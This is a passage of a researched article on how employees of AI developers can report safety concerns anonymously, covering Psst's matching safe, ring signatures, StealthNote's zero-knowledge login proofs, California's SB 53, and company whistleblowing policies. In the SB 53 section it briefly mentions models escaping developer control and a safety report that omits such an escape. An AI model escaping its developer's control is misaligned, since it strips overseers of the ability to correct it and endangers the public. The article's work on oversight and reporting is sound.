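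A story can also go unreported when the people who have the evidence don't know about each other. In CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025), Gibson recalls three Meta employees who each had part of the evidence about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Each went to a different journalist or campaign group, and the story never came out.

A joint report can be harder to trace as well, because comparing access lists works best when all the facts came from one person.

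Psst modelled the safe loosely on Callisto, a tool that matches students' reports of sexual assault when they name the same attacker. A danger at an AI developer is harder to match precisely than an attacker's identity, and only a few people may know about it.

Suppose 12 people know about a failed safety test. The engineer makes a deposit, and each of the other 11 has a 2% chance of doing the same. The chance of at least one match is

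1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 20%

The chance of a match is about 6% if only four people know, but a match is almost certain if 400 do. Matching therefore works best when many people know a fact and each is already fairly well hidden, and worst for an engineer who is one of four suspects. The calculation also assumes that colleagues act independently, but they don't. A shocking incident might prompt several deposits in one week, and a well-publicised dismissal might deter everyone from making one.

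Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reports that technology companies are increasingly dividing information so that fewer employees see the whole picture. Combining accounts from different teams therefore becomes more useful, but two people are less likely to describe the same event.

### Dangers that can't wait, and planted deposits

A matching deposit can take a long time to arrive. If one arrives once a year on average, the chance of getting one in the next month is about 8%, which is little use to an engineer who thinks a dangerous model will be released in three weeks. Depositors can instead ask for a lawyer at once, and Psst aims to arrange a meeting within five days, or sooner for those who contact it on Signal. Gibson told GIJN that most people so far had wanted to talk to a lawyer immediately.

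This relies on depositors recognising that their information is urgent. Someone who underestimates a danger and chooses to wait for a match will hear nothing, because no lawyer reads the account. The Harvard design would be stricter, because Psst would be unable to read the account.

An employer that suspected somebody was about to report the failed test could also have a loyal employee deposit a similar concern and wait for a call from Psst. A call would show that somebody else had made a deposit. The employer could try this with several department labels to learn which team the other depositor was on, then search that team's access logs.

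Psst has some protection against this. A lawyer reads both accounts before contacting anyone and might notice that one is false. The lawyers also don't tell depositors who the others are or what they wrote, so the planted employee wouldn't get a name unless the real depositor agreed to meet. But the lawyer's call would still reveal that someone else had deposited a similar account. Psst could reduce this risk by checking the newer depositor carefully before telling either depositor about a match.

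In an early funding proposal, Psst acknowledged that the first version of the safe had problems with authentication and spam. Harvard's engineers responded with several ways for depositors to prove where they work. In one, an employee emails a computer-generated grocery list from their work account to their personal one, and the mail server's digital signature shows that the message came from the company. Trapp adds that Psst has found little risk of outsiders posing as insiders at large organisations, and that lawyers or journalists would filter out false reports later.

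None of this stops the employer, which can create as many genuine work accounts as it likes. Requiring three matching deposits instead of two would force it to plant two deposits instead of one, but would also make genuine matches much rarer. In the example with 12 people, the chance of one would fall from 20% to about 2%.

### What a lawyer adds

Legal privilege lets a client keep communications with a lawyer secret, even from a court, if their purpose was to get legal advice. Psst tells depositors that their deposit is privileged if they choose to hear from a lawyer, now or after a match, because that choice confirms they want legal advice. A deposit that someone stores only for themselves may have a weaker claim to privilege, since they haven't asked anyone for advice.

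Privilege generally covers what the client told the lawyer, not the facts themselves. An employer can still ask an employee under oath what happened during a test, and it can search its own logs. A company document doesn't become privileged just because an employee gave it to a lawyer, and taking it may still break the employee's contract. Privilege also doesn't stop a hacker or a government that ignores the law.

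A lawyer can also act as a go-between. Psst's lawyers may file a report with a regulator, brief members of Congress or approach a journalist without naming the client, and can pass questions back to the client. The client can stay anonymous even to Psst. The first consultation is free, and lawyers in Psst's network then work unpaid or for a share of any award. Psst also offers help with media, mental health and physical security. Physical security can matter, since Beri and Baker found that four of the 30 whistleblowers they studied had received death threats.

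The two services can work together. AIWI refers people who are still worried to legal organisations, including Psst, and offers to introduce those organisations to the experts it has found, where the law allows. An engineer could start with a vague question to Third Opinion, then show a lawyer the actual test results and have the lawyer consult the same expert. Whether privilege would also cover the expert depends on local law and how the lawyer arranges the consultation.

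### Results so far

Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, including 55 deposits in the safe, GIJN reports. Gibson said the matching had worked at least once but couldn't give details. One known match is few for 55 deposits, which make 1,485 possible pairs, but most depositors were not waiting for a match.

One deposit came from Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who sued Meta for allegedly ignoring serious security flaws. Psst helped him find a lawyer. It also represented former Microsoft employees who revealed that the company was selling AI to oil companies while promoting its use against climate change. Gibson told TIME that because they were a group, Microsoft couldn't immediately tell who had provided the information. The employees were already Psst's clients when the safe opened, so their case supports reporting in groups but doesn't show whether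 the safe can bring a group together.

It is not publicly known how many depositors work at AI developers, or whether any suffered retaliation. Psst's description of the safe's security mentions no outside audit. AIWI does not say how many people have used Third Opinion or what they did with the answers. It says its GlobaLeaks installation is regularly tested but gives no results. GlobaLeaks has a policy of commissioning outside audits of its software, but these can't show whether AIWI has set up its server safely.

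### The 22 cases

In March 2026 AIWI published a collection of six named cases and 16 anonymous ones from AI and technology companies. AIWI compiled it from public sources and did not ask the companies for their side, so it is not a reliable record of what support services achieve.

The six named cases include Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and Frances Haugen's disclosure of Facebook's internal documents. AIWI reports that all six had some effect on the company, which is unsurprising because cases with no effect rarely become well known. Three of the six people founded organisations, while Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. AIWI says in its announcement that people tried internal channels first, but its case list shows only external channels for Haugen and Kokotajlo.

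The 16 anonymous cases all come from press reports between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists seven about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic. They include the *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, and the Reuters report on a Meta policy that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta then revised the policy.

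AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. Its figures only weakly support this, because it compared press stories from a single year with a few well-known people chosen from nearly a decade. Some of the "anonymous" cases also had named sources, and others relied on government officials. The journalists probably knew who their sources were and kept their identities confidential, and the collection doesn't show whether any employer later identified them.

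AIWI lists a single insider for only two of the 16 cases. The testing story had eight sources, and more than 30 current and former xAI workers spoke to Business Insider about users' requests for child sexual abuse material. In these cases, journalists found the matching accounts themselves by contacting employees one by one.

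## Crypto-Drop: proving employment without giving a name

Someone who receives an anonymous report through SecureDrop can't easily tell whether it came from an AI developer's engineer or a hoaxer who has never worked there. A journalist who contacts employees one by one doesn't have this problem, because the journalist knows who they are.

In January 2026 a Reddit user claiming to be a software engineer accused an unnamed food delivery company of giving its drivers a "desperation score" and hiding well-paid orders from the most desperate. The post got 86,000 upvotes. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the journalist Casey Newton recounts asking the user for proof. The user sent a photo of an Uber Eats badge, then an 18-page technical paper marked "Confidential", which fooled Newton at first. But Google's Gemini detected a Google AI watermark in the badge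 photo. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and later deleted the account used for the conversation.

A frightened engineer might also have refused to give a name. The usual proofs of employment can all identify the sender. A real badge shows a name, a message from a work email address passes through the employer's server, and an internal document may contain a canary trap.

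One way round this is to have a trusted middleman check. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter opposing some military uses of AI. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), signers could stay anonymous, but the letter said all signatures were verified. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted over 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous. The anonymous signers presumably had to trust the organisers with their names, which cryptography can make unnecessary.

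### A ring of five

A digital signature normally shows who signed a message. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced the ring signature, which shows only that someone in a chosen group signed the message.

Suppose that five engineers at an AI developer have public keys, and the third wants to report a failed safety test. Each public key defines a function that turns a number x into another number y. Anyone can calculate y from x, but only the owner of the private key can go backwards and find the x that gives a chosen y. In a simplified version, the engineer takes five steps:

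1. Calculate a target from the text of the report, using a public rule. Say it is 25.
2. Pick a random x for each of the other four and put it through that person's function. Say the results are 3, 8, 1 and 6, which add up to 18.
3. Subtract 18 from 25, which leaves 7 for the engineer's own y.
4. Use the private key to find the x that gives 7.
5. Send the report, the five public keys and the five x values.

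The journalist puts each x through its owner's function, adds the results and gets 25. An outsider could have done everything except step 4. The journalist can't tell which of the five did that step, because any of them could have produced the same five values.

Plain addition is not secure. Some keys use a function based on cubing, and every whole number is the sum of nine cubes, so an outsider could forge a signature for a ring of nine. The real scheme links the numbers in a loop instead:

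E(y₅ ⊕ E(y₄ ⊕ E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))))) = v

Here v is a random starting number, ⊕ is a reversible way of combining two numbers, and E scrambles the result with a key calculated from the report. The engineer works forwards from v past the first two colleagues, and backwards from v past the fifth and fourth. Only one value of y₃ joins the two ends, and the engineer uses their private key to calculate x₃ from it. If someone changes a word of the report, E changes and the loop no longer closes.

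Rivest and colleagues prove that every member of the ring would have been equally likely to produce the same signature, so even someone with unlimited computing power can't identify the signer from the signature. The other four members don't have to agree to join the ring, or even know about it.

The engineer can also keep a way to prove later that they made the report, which could help them, for instance, contest a dismissal. If they generate the four random numbers from a secret seed, revealing the seed proves who signed. But an investigator who finds the seed can also use it to prove who signed.

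### Keys for people who have none

Ring signatures need public keys, and most office workers don't have one that outsiders can look up. *Crypto-Book* (Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues, 2014) solved this by assigning keys to Facebook accounts. An engineer can look up colleagues' public keys by their Facebook usernames, even if those colleagues have never heard of Crypto-Book. The engineer then collects their own private key by logging in through Facebook.

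A single server that held all the private keys could sign as anyone, so each server holds only part of every key. The small numbers from the SecureDrop example, where only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, can illustrate this. Suppose one server gives the engineer the secret part 2 and another gives 4. The private key is their sum, 6. The servers publish 5² = 2 and 5⁴ = 4, and anyone can multiply these to get the public key, 8, which equals 5⁶, without knowing the private key.

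The engineer has to trust only one of the servers, since all of them would have to cooperate to reconstruct the key. But Facebook could impersonate the engineer and collect the key. Crypto-Book can also require a PayPal login, so that Facebook and PayPal would have to cooperate to do this.

Collecting a key can also give the engineer away. If only one employee collects one and a signed report appears an hour later, a dishonest server could connect the report to that employee. Crypto-Book therefore lets a user anonymously request invitations for a list of people, including themselves. This helps only if some of the others accept, and one of them might show the invitation to the security team.

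Crypto-Drop, by Maheswaran and colleagues, extends SecureDrop. The source chooses a ring and signs the document before submitting it, and the journalist's software checks the signature and shows who is in the ring. The researchers' working prototype added only 35 lines of code to SecureDrop. Signing and submitting a document took 66.5 seconds, compared with 17.5 seconds to submit an unsigned one. Opening and checking a signed document took the journalist 49.8 seconds, compared with 27 seconds to open an unsigned one. Calculating the signature took about half a second for a ring of 100.

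Speed is therefore not much of an obstacle, but checking the ring is. The signature proves only that the source controls one of the 100 Facebook accounts, so a hoaxer could add their own account to those of 99 real engineers and produce a valid signature. The journalist has to check that every member works at the company, and can't rely on Facebook profiles for this because people can list any employer they like.

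*Git-Ring; Easy SSH Ring Signatures* describes a tool that uses keys programmers already have. GitHub, where developers share code, publishes the public keys that its users log in with. The tool can build a ring from the members of a company's GitHub organisation, which is harder for a hoaxer to join. The tool's developer warns that nobody has audited it.

Ring signatures have found little use in whistleblowing. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* says their only real use is in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who is paying. The author has made tools for ring signatures but doesn't expect many Anthropic or OpenAI employees to join a network that would make their keys available for these signatures.

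### Proving a login without showing it

Most employees have a work account. StealthNote, a message board that was running in 2025, lets people use a Google work account to post as an unnamed member of their company. It relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

In an example with the same small numbers, the engineer wants to prove that they know the secret 6 behind the public key 8.

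1. The engineer picks a random number, 10, and sends 5¹⁰ = 9.
2. The checker replies with a random number, 4.
3. The engineer calculates 10 + 4 × 6 = 34 and sends 12, because the powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps.
4. The checker calculates 5¹² = 18 and 9 × 8⁴ = 18, and sees that they match.

The checker doesn't know the 10, so can't work out the 6 from the 12. Someone who didn't know the 6 could pass only by guessing the checker's number in advance, which is practically impossible with the huge numbers real systems use.

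StealthNote proves a more complicated statement, about a login. mempirate (2025) explains that the user's browser first creates a temporary key pair. When the user signs in, the browser sends Google a number derived from the temporary public key, in a field called the nonce. Google returns a signed token that contains the user's email address, the time and the nonce. The browser then proves that Google signed a token containing this nonce and an email address at this company. The token stays on the user's device. The user signs messages with the temporary key. Other users can check the proof in their own browsers (Lisa A., *StealthNote*, 2025).

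| Who | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| Readers | The message, the company's domain, and the temporary public key and its expiry |
| StealthNote's server | The same, plus when the message arrived and, unless the user hides it, their internet address |
| Google | The account, the time, the nonce and the fact that the user signed in to StealthNote |
| The employer | Possibly the account, the time and the app, because it administers the work accounts, and anything it records on its own laptops and network |

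The proof hides the user's name from readers, but the login can reveal it to the employer, which for an engineer at Google is also the login provider. If 80 of a company's 4,000 employees each sign in to StealthNote once during a 40-hour working week, about two will do so in any given hour. An employer that can see these logins and checks the hour before a post appeared will have about three suspects, the author and two others. Waiting before posting makes the list longer, but the user can wait only until the temporary key expires.

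The nonce can create a second link between the report and the account. Fischietto's *How It Works* describes a similar service for whistleblowers, in which the nonce is a hash of the report, a short fingerprint calculated from its text. If a newspaper printed the whole report, anyone with Google's record of the nonces could calculate the same hash and find the account. mempirate explains that zkLogin, a system for cryptocurrency transactions, prevents this kind of match by mixing in extra random data before calculating the hash. A whistleblowing service should do the same.

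### Avoiding the employer's login

The Harvard engineers who worked with Psst looked for ways to prove employment without the employer noticing. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Trapp describes two prototypes besides the emailed grocery list. One is for employees whose work email address LinkedIn or GitHub has already confirmed. A browser extension proves that the site lists a confirmed address at the company, while hiding the employee's name. The employer isn't involved, and former employees can use it too if they confirmed the address before leaving. But mempirate points out that a user could forge a record of what a website sent them, so such proofs need a third party to vouch for the record.

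The other prototype checks whether the person is using the company's network. To hide the visit, it disguises the connection as one to an ordinary website, which forwards it to Psst's server. The server then issues a token that the employee can use later. This works best for large organisations with well-known internet addresses, and a guest on the same network might also pass.

The grocery list is easier to use but leaves an email in the employer's records. The list generator is public, so an employer could study its output and search for staff who had emailed themselves similar lists.

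### What a valid proof leaves open

Proof of employment would probably have exposed the Uber Eats hoaxer sooner, but it doesn't show that a report is true. An employee can be mistaken or lie, or use AI to fabricate a technical paper as easily as an outsider. Newton also showed the paper to a former ridesharing engineer, who found several mistakes. A journalist would need that kind of check even if the source had a valid signature. If newsrooms began to expect signatures, they might ignore an honest contractor who had no company account.

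The same credibility can help someone leak trade secrets. *A Quick Intro to Ring Signatures* gives the example of a complex formula that would be expensive to test. A competitor might ignore the formula if a stranger sent it, but pay to test it if a signature showed that it came from an insider. The same could be true of a method for training AI models.

### How small a ring to choose

A source who proves they are one of the five people who ran the test is a much better witness than one who proves only that they are one of 4,000 employees and might work in the canteen. But choosing the smaller ring reduces the source's anonymity from about 12 bits to 2.3.

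If only 12 people knew about the failed test, disclosing it limits the suspects to those 12, however large the ring is. The engineer may therefore gain credibility with little loss of anonymity by choosing a ring of exactly those 12. Leaving out four of them would be a mistake, because it would reduce the suspects to eight.

A smaller ring also puts more suspicion on each colleague in it, none of whom agreed to join. A journalist can reduce this harm by checking the ring privately and not publishing the list. StealthNote users don't have to choose a ring, because the proof always covers everyone with an account at the company's domain.

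### One person or several

With ordinary ring signatures, nobody can tell whether two reports came from the same person. Five signed complaints about a safety team might come from five engineers or from one. This would be a serious weakness in a matching service like Psst's.

Crypto-Drop uses linkable ring signatures, which show when the same key has signed twice, so one person can't easily pose as several, and a journalist can tell when two reports come from the same source. However, only signatures made with the same key can be linked. In the GitHub tool's own example, six people have nine keys between them, so one person could look like two or three in a linkable version of that tool.

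Linking also helps an employer narrow its search, because two reports with linked signatures probably came from one person, who should appear on the access lists for both. A source who doesn't need a continuing conversation is safer with signatures that nobody can link.

Linkable signatures have another weakness. Maheswaran and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains a private key can tell whether it made an earlier signature. An employer could ask all 12 people in a ring to collect their keys and use them to prove they hadn't signed. The signer would then have to refuse, which would look suspicious if the others complied, or hand over a key that identified them. Crypto-Book addresses this by replacing the keys every few months, after which its servers can't reissue the old ones. With the original kind of ring signature, a private key doesn't show whether its owner signed.

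Linkable signatures may suit petitions better than disclosures, because signing a petition reveals no inside knowledge. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories to a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous. If each employee had only one key, linkable signatures could have shown readers that these were 267 different employees, without the organisers learning their names.

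## California's SB 53: anonymous reporting inside the company

A company that receives an anonymous warning about a failed safety test hardly needs cryptographic proof that the sender works there, because it can check whether the test took place. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to accept such warnings from some of their staff. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025.

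Congress could still override SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one federal proposal that might suspend it.

### Which companies and which dangers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The ban on retaliation covers every frontier developer, but only large ones must provide an anonymous channel.

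According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large frontier developer. The list is probably longer by now, though developers often don't publish how much computing power they use.

An employee can report either a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or else to property damage or losses of "more than one billion dollars". The harm has to come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

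- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out some odd results. A risk of 49 deaths doesn't count, and neither does a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person tells the model to carry out doesn't count either, however large.

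SB 53 can protect employees who speak up before any harm occurs, because a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable, although a comparison table in San Francisco Public Press lists these employees as unprotected. But the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the harm could be large enough to count as catastrophic, which is hard to judge for a kind of accident that has never happened.

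A violation may be easier to report than a danger. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. An engineer who knows that a published safety report leaves out a model's escape might therefore be able to report the omission without estimating how many people the model could have killed. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also protects any employee who reports a violation to the government or to a manager. SB 53 protects only "covered employees" when the danger they report breaks no law.

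### What the company must provide

A large developer must offer a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously. It must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

The Act doesn't define "reasonable". LawAI warns that a company could assign the channel to an executive who might be the subject of a report, or to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. Luskin (2025) adds in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the Act requires anonymity but sets no rules on confidentiality, which matters once someone at the company knows who the reporter is.

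Frontier developers may not retaliate against covered employees for disclosing this kind of information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such disclosures. Journalists are not among the protected recipients.

An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

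LawAI found that good faith is enough to make an anonymous report, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the report is right. Someone who reports an honest hunch may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses them.

SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a developer from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report. British regulators fined the head of Barclays for doing this.

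### When only safety staff qualify

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments in early September 2025 narrowed protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". AI companies had argued that whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly.

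Nobody knows yet how many people the definition covers. Critical safety incidents include some thefts of model weights, so LawAI thinks a court could count everyone who works on information security. A court could also count only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks.

Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, of whom 400 are covered on the broad reading and 40 on the narrow one. If only covered employees can use the channel, sending a report removes 3.3 bits of the sender's anonymity on the broad reading and 6.6 on the narrow one, regardless of its contents.

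Some of this loss of anonymity would occur anyway because of what the report itself reveals. If 12 people knew about the failed test and all of them are covered, restricting the channel to covered employees doesn't narrow the suspects further. If only five are covered, the restriction cuts the suspects from 12 to five.

A developer can avoid this by opening the channel to everyone. OpenAI appears to have done so, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), since its policy doesn't restrict who may use its anonymous hotline.

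The Act's duty to tell covered employees about their rights could undo some of the benefit. A company can post a notice in the workplace, or it can send a written notice once a year and have each covered employee acknowledge it. If only the 40 covered employees received and acknowledged the written notice, they would know the law protects them, but the security team would have a list of suspects. Sending the notice to all 4,000 employees avoids creating that list but leaves people unsure whether they are covered.

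### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its non-disparagement agreements. The 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, replaced it. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models, and leaves other wrongdoing to policies that Anthropic had not published, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

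| | SB 53's minimum | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Covered employees | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for OpenAI | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the Act | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymous reports | Required | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, through the vendor NAVEX |
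| Who receives them | Not specified | The Compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If an executive is the subject | That person doesn't get the quarterly report | A check for conflicts of interest, but no separate route | Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president |

OpenAI can write back to an anonymous reporter through the Integrity Line, ask for more information and suggest a meeting, which the reporter may refuse. Someone who goes to a manager or the Compliance team in person has confidentiality but not anonymity. Outside the EU, the policy limits who learns the person's name but doesn't require OpenAI to ask for consent before sharing it.

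Under the policy, OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. For misconduct, an investigator collects documents and interviews people. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team and subject experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can escalate the concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. OpenAI promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over.

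This could work well if the decision-makers had never seen the failed test. It is less useful to an engineer who thinks the decision-makers saw the test and made a bad choice, because Compliance can close the matter by finding that the proper people made the decision.

AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things without writing them down.

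The policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct that staff should report, so the Integrity Line can receive both warnings about a danger and accusations against the person who disclosed it. The security team, which reportedly uses ChatGPT to look for leakers, is one of the teams that may lead a misconduct investigation.

Jared Kaplan was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer when the policy came out. An officer who knows the rules and the models can understand a technical report quickly, but may also have approved the decision it criticises. Anthropic has committed to internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, which AIWI describes as a first for a leading AI company. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels for safety concerns, an emergency alert system and a general forum, but describes only the channel for reporting breaches of its scaling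 policy as anonymous.

xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a private one, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025)). The institute also scored eight developers on the quality of their policies, and none averaged more than 4.9 out of 10 (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025)). Those scores are older than Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's revision.

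### A work laptop and a private phone

OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata" of an anonymous report on the Integrity Line. This statement covers the hotline but not what the company's own laptops and network record.

Suppose an engineer reports the failed test from a work laptop. One link in OpenAI's policy is a short internal address, which normally works only on a company's own network. The server that redirects it may log who clicked, and the network can record a connection to the hotline's site. The company also knows roughly when the report arrived.

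If 20 of the 4,000 employees visit the hotline's site in a 40-hour week, one visits every two hours on average. There is then a 61% chance that nobody else visited in the hour before the report arrived.

The monthly updates that SB 53 requires create more visits. If the engineer reads three updates at work, each in the week it appears, the expected number of colleagues who happened to visit in all three weeks is

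4,000 × 0.005³ = 0.0005

Compliance staff visit the site far more often than this assumes, but the company knows who they are.

If the engineer instead uses mobile data on a private phone with no company management software, the employer's records show none of this. The hotline's server still receives the phone's internet address and the time of each visit. Tor would hide the address if the site accepts Tor connections. A spoken report is riskier because somebody may recognise the voice.

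An outside vendor probably holds these records. Anthropic uses NAVEX, and the web address of OpenAI's Integrity Line is outside OpenAI's domain, which suggests that another company hosts it. Unless its contract or the law forbids it, a vendor could pass on whatever it stores, which might include internet addresses, login times, voice recordings and the metadata of attached files. A court could order it to hand over the same material. An investigator would usually also need the internet provider's records to link an internet address to a name.

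OpenAI's promise covers only what OpenAI itself can see, so it could be true even if the vendor kept every address. The policy doesn't mention what the vendor logs, how long it keeps the logs or how it would respond to a subpoena. Staff have to take the anonymity on trust, which falls short of the "verifiably anonymous process" that the Right to Warn signatories wanted. A developer could come closer by accepting reports over Tor, as AIWI does for Third Opinion, and by having the vendor deliver them once a week without submission times.

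Neither device hides the report's contents from the employer. A journalist can leave out details that only three people knew, but a hotline gives the company the full text, which it can compare with access logs and with the writing of everyone who knew about the test.

### Whether employees know and trust the channels

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which more than 35 people and organisations have joined. Its open call, in AIWI's *AI Companies*, asks developers to publish at least their whistleblowing policies, and encourages them to publish results too, such as how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how many reporters later leave the company. AIWI argues that a policy contains no trade secrets, so a developer loses nothing by publishing one.

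One AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Karl Koch of AIWI wouldn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish.

AIWI also interviewed current and former staff and contractors of leading AI companies, and reports that many didn't know about their employer's system or didn't understand it. One person said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. A former employee said managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training, so even finding out how to report anonymously could leave a record.

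These interviews are weak evidence of how common the problem is. AIWI doesn't say how many people it spoke to, and those who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be more worried than their colleagues. Companies could find out with an anonymous staff survey, but AIWI found that none of the major developers had published figures on how well their reporting systems work.

Recent dismissals at OpenAI probably haven't helped. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Koch points out that OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers two days after its president signed a voluntary accord on working with outside evaluators.

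### Reporting inside first

A developer can act on an internal report faster than anyone else. If the head of a safety team learns that a test result was wrong, the company can postpone a release the same day. A regulator would first have to understand the test and then find a legal power to intervene. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk unless somebody has broken the law.

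Colleagues may also know that a later test fixed the problem, or that the failure was worse than the engineer realised. The engineer can attach the full results without giving trade secrets, or instructions for misusing a model, to anyone outside the company.

Some evidence suggests that internal reporting helps companies too. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The link may be partly because well-run firms both encourage reports and break fewer rules.

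Internal reporting helps less when senior managers already know about the danger and have accepted it. They may learn little from the report except that somebody objects. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest.

AIWI also cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. People who had reported internally first accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, compared with 75% of its successful cases. If 75% of all whistleblowers start inside, retaliation is

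(95/75) ÷ (5/25) ≈ 6.3

times as likely for them as for those who go straight outside. But successful cases may not be typical of all reports. Much of the difference could also come from employers knowing who complained, which an anonymous hotline is supposed to prevent, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk of using one.

Reporting only to the company can also leave someone without legal protection. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court decided that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation doesn't protect people who report securities violations internally but not to the SEC. A company's own promise not to retaliate may be hard to enforce, because most American technology workers have contracts that let their employers dismiss them at will. AIWI therefore recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern, even through an anonymous hotline.

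### What a stock-market listing adds

If a developer is listed on an American exchange, Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires its board's audit committee to set up a procedure for complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to use it confidentially and anonymously. Alphabet and Meta already have this duty.

Any employee can use the procedure, whether or not they work on safety, and the complaint doesn't have to involve 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The audit committee consists of independent directors, so executives accused in a complaint are not in charge of handling it.

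But the duty covers only accounting and auditing. A report that the company hid a test failure would not normally qualify, though it might if the company had also hidden from its auditors the compensation it expected to pay for an accident. A publicly traded AI developer could let the same committee receive anonymous safety reports, but neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor SB 53 requires it to.

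## The EU AI Office's tool and American law: reporting to a government

An engineer whose managers already know about a failed safety test might turn to a regulator, which may be able to demand the test results and fine the company. On 24 November 2025, an online tool for such reports was opened by the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the first channel of its kind in the world. The United States has no federal equivalent, so an American engineer first has to work out which law, if any, the company has broken.

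### Using the AI Office's tool

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models, or AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People outside the EU can use it too.

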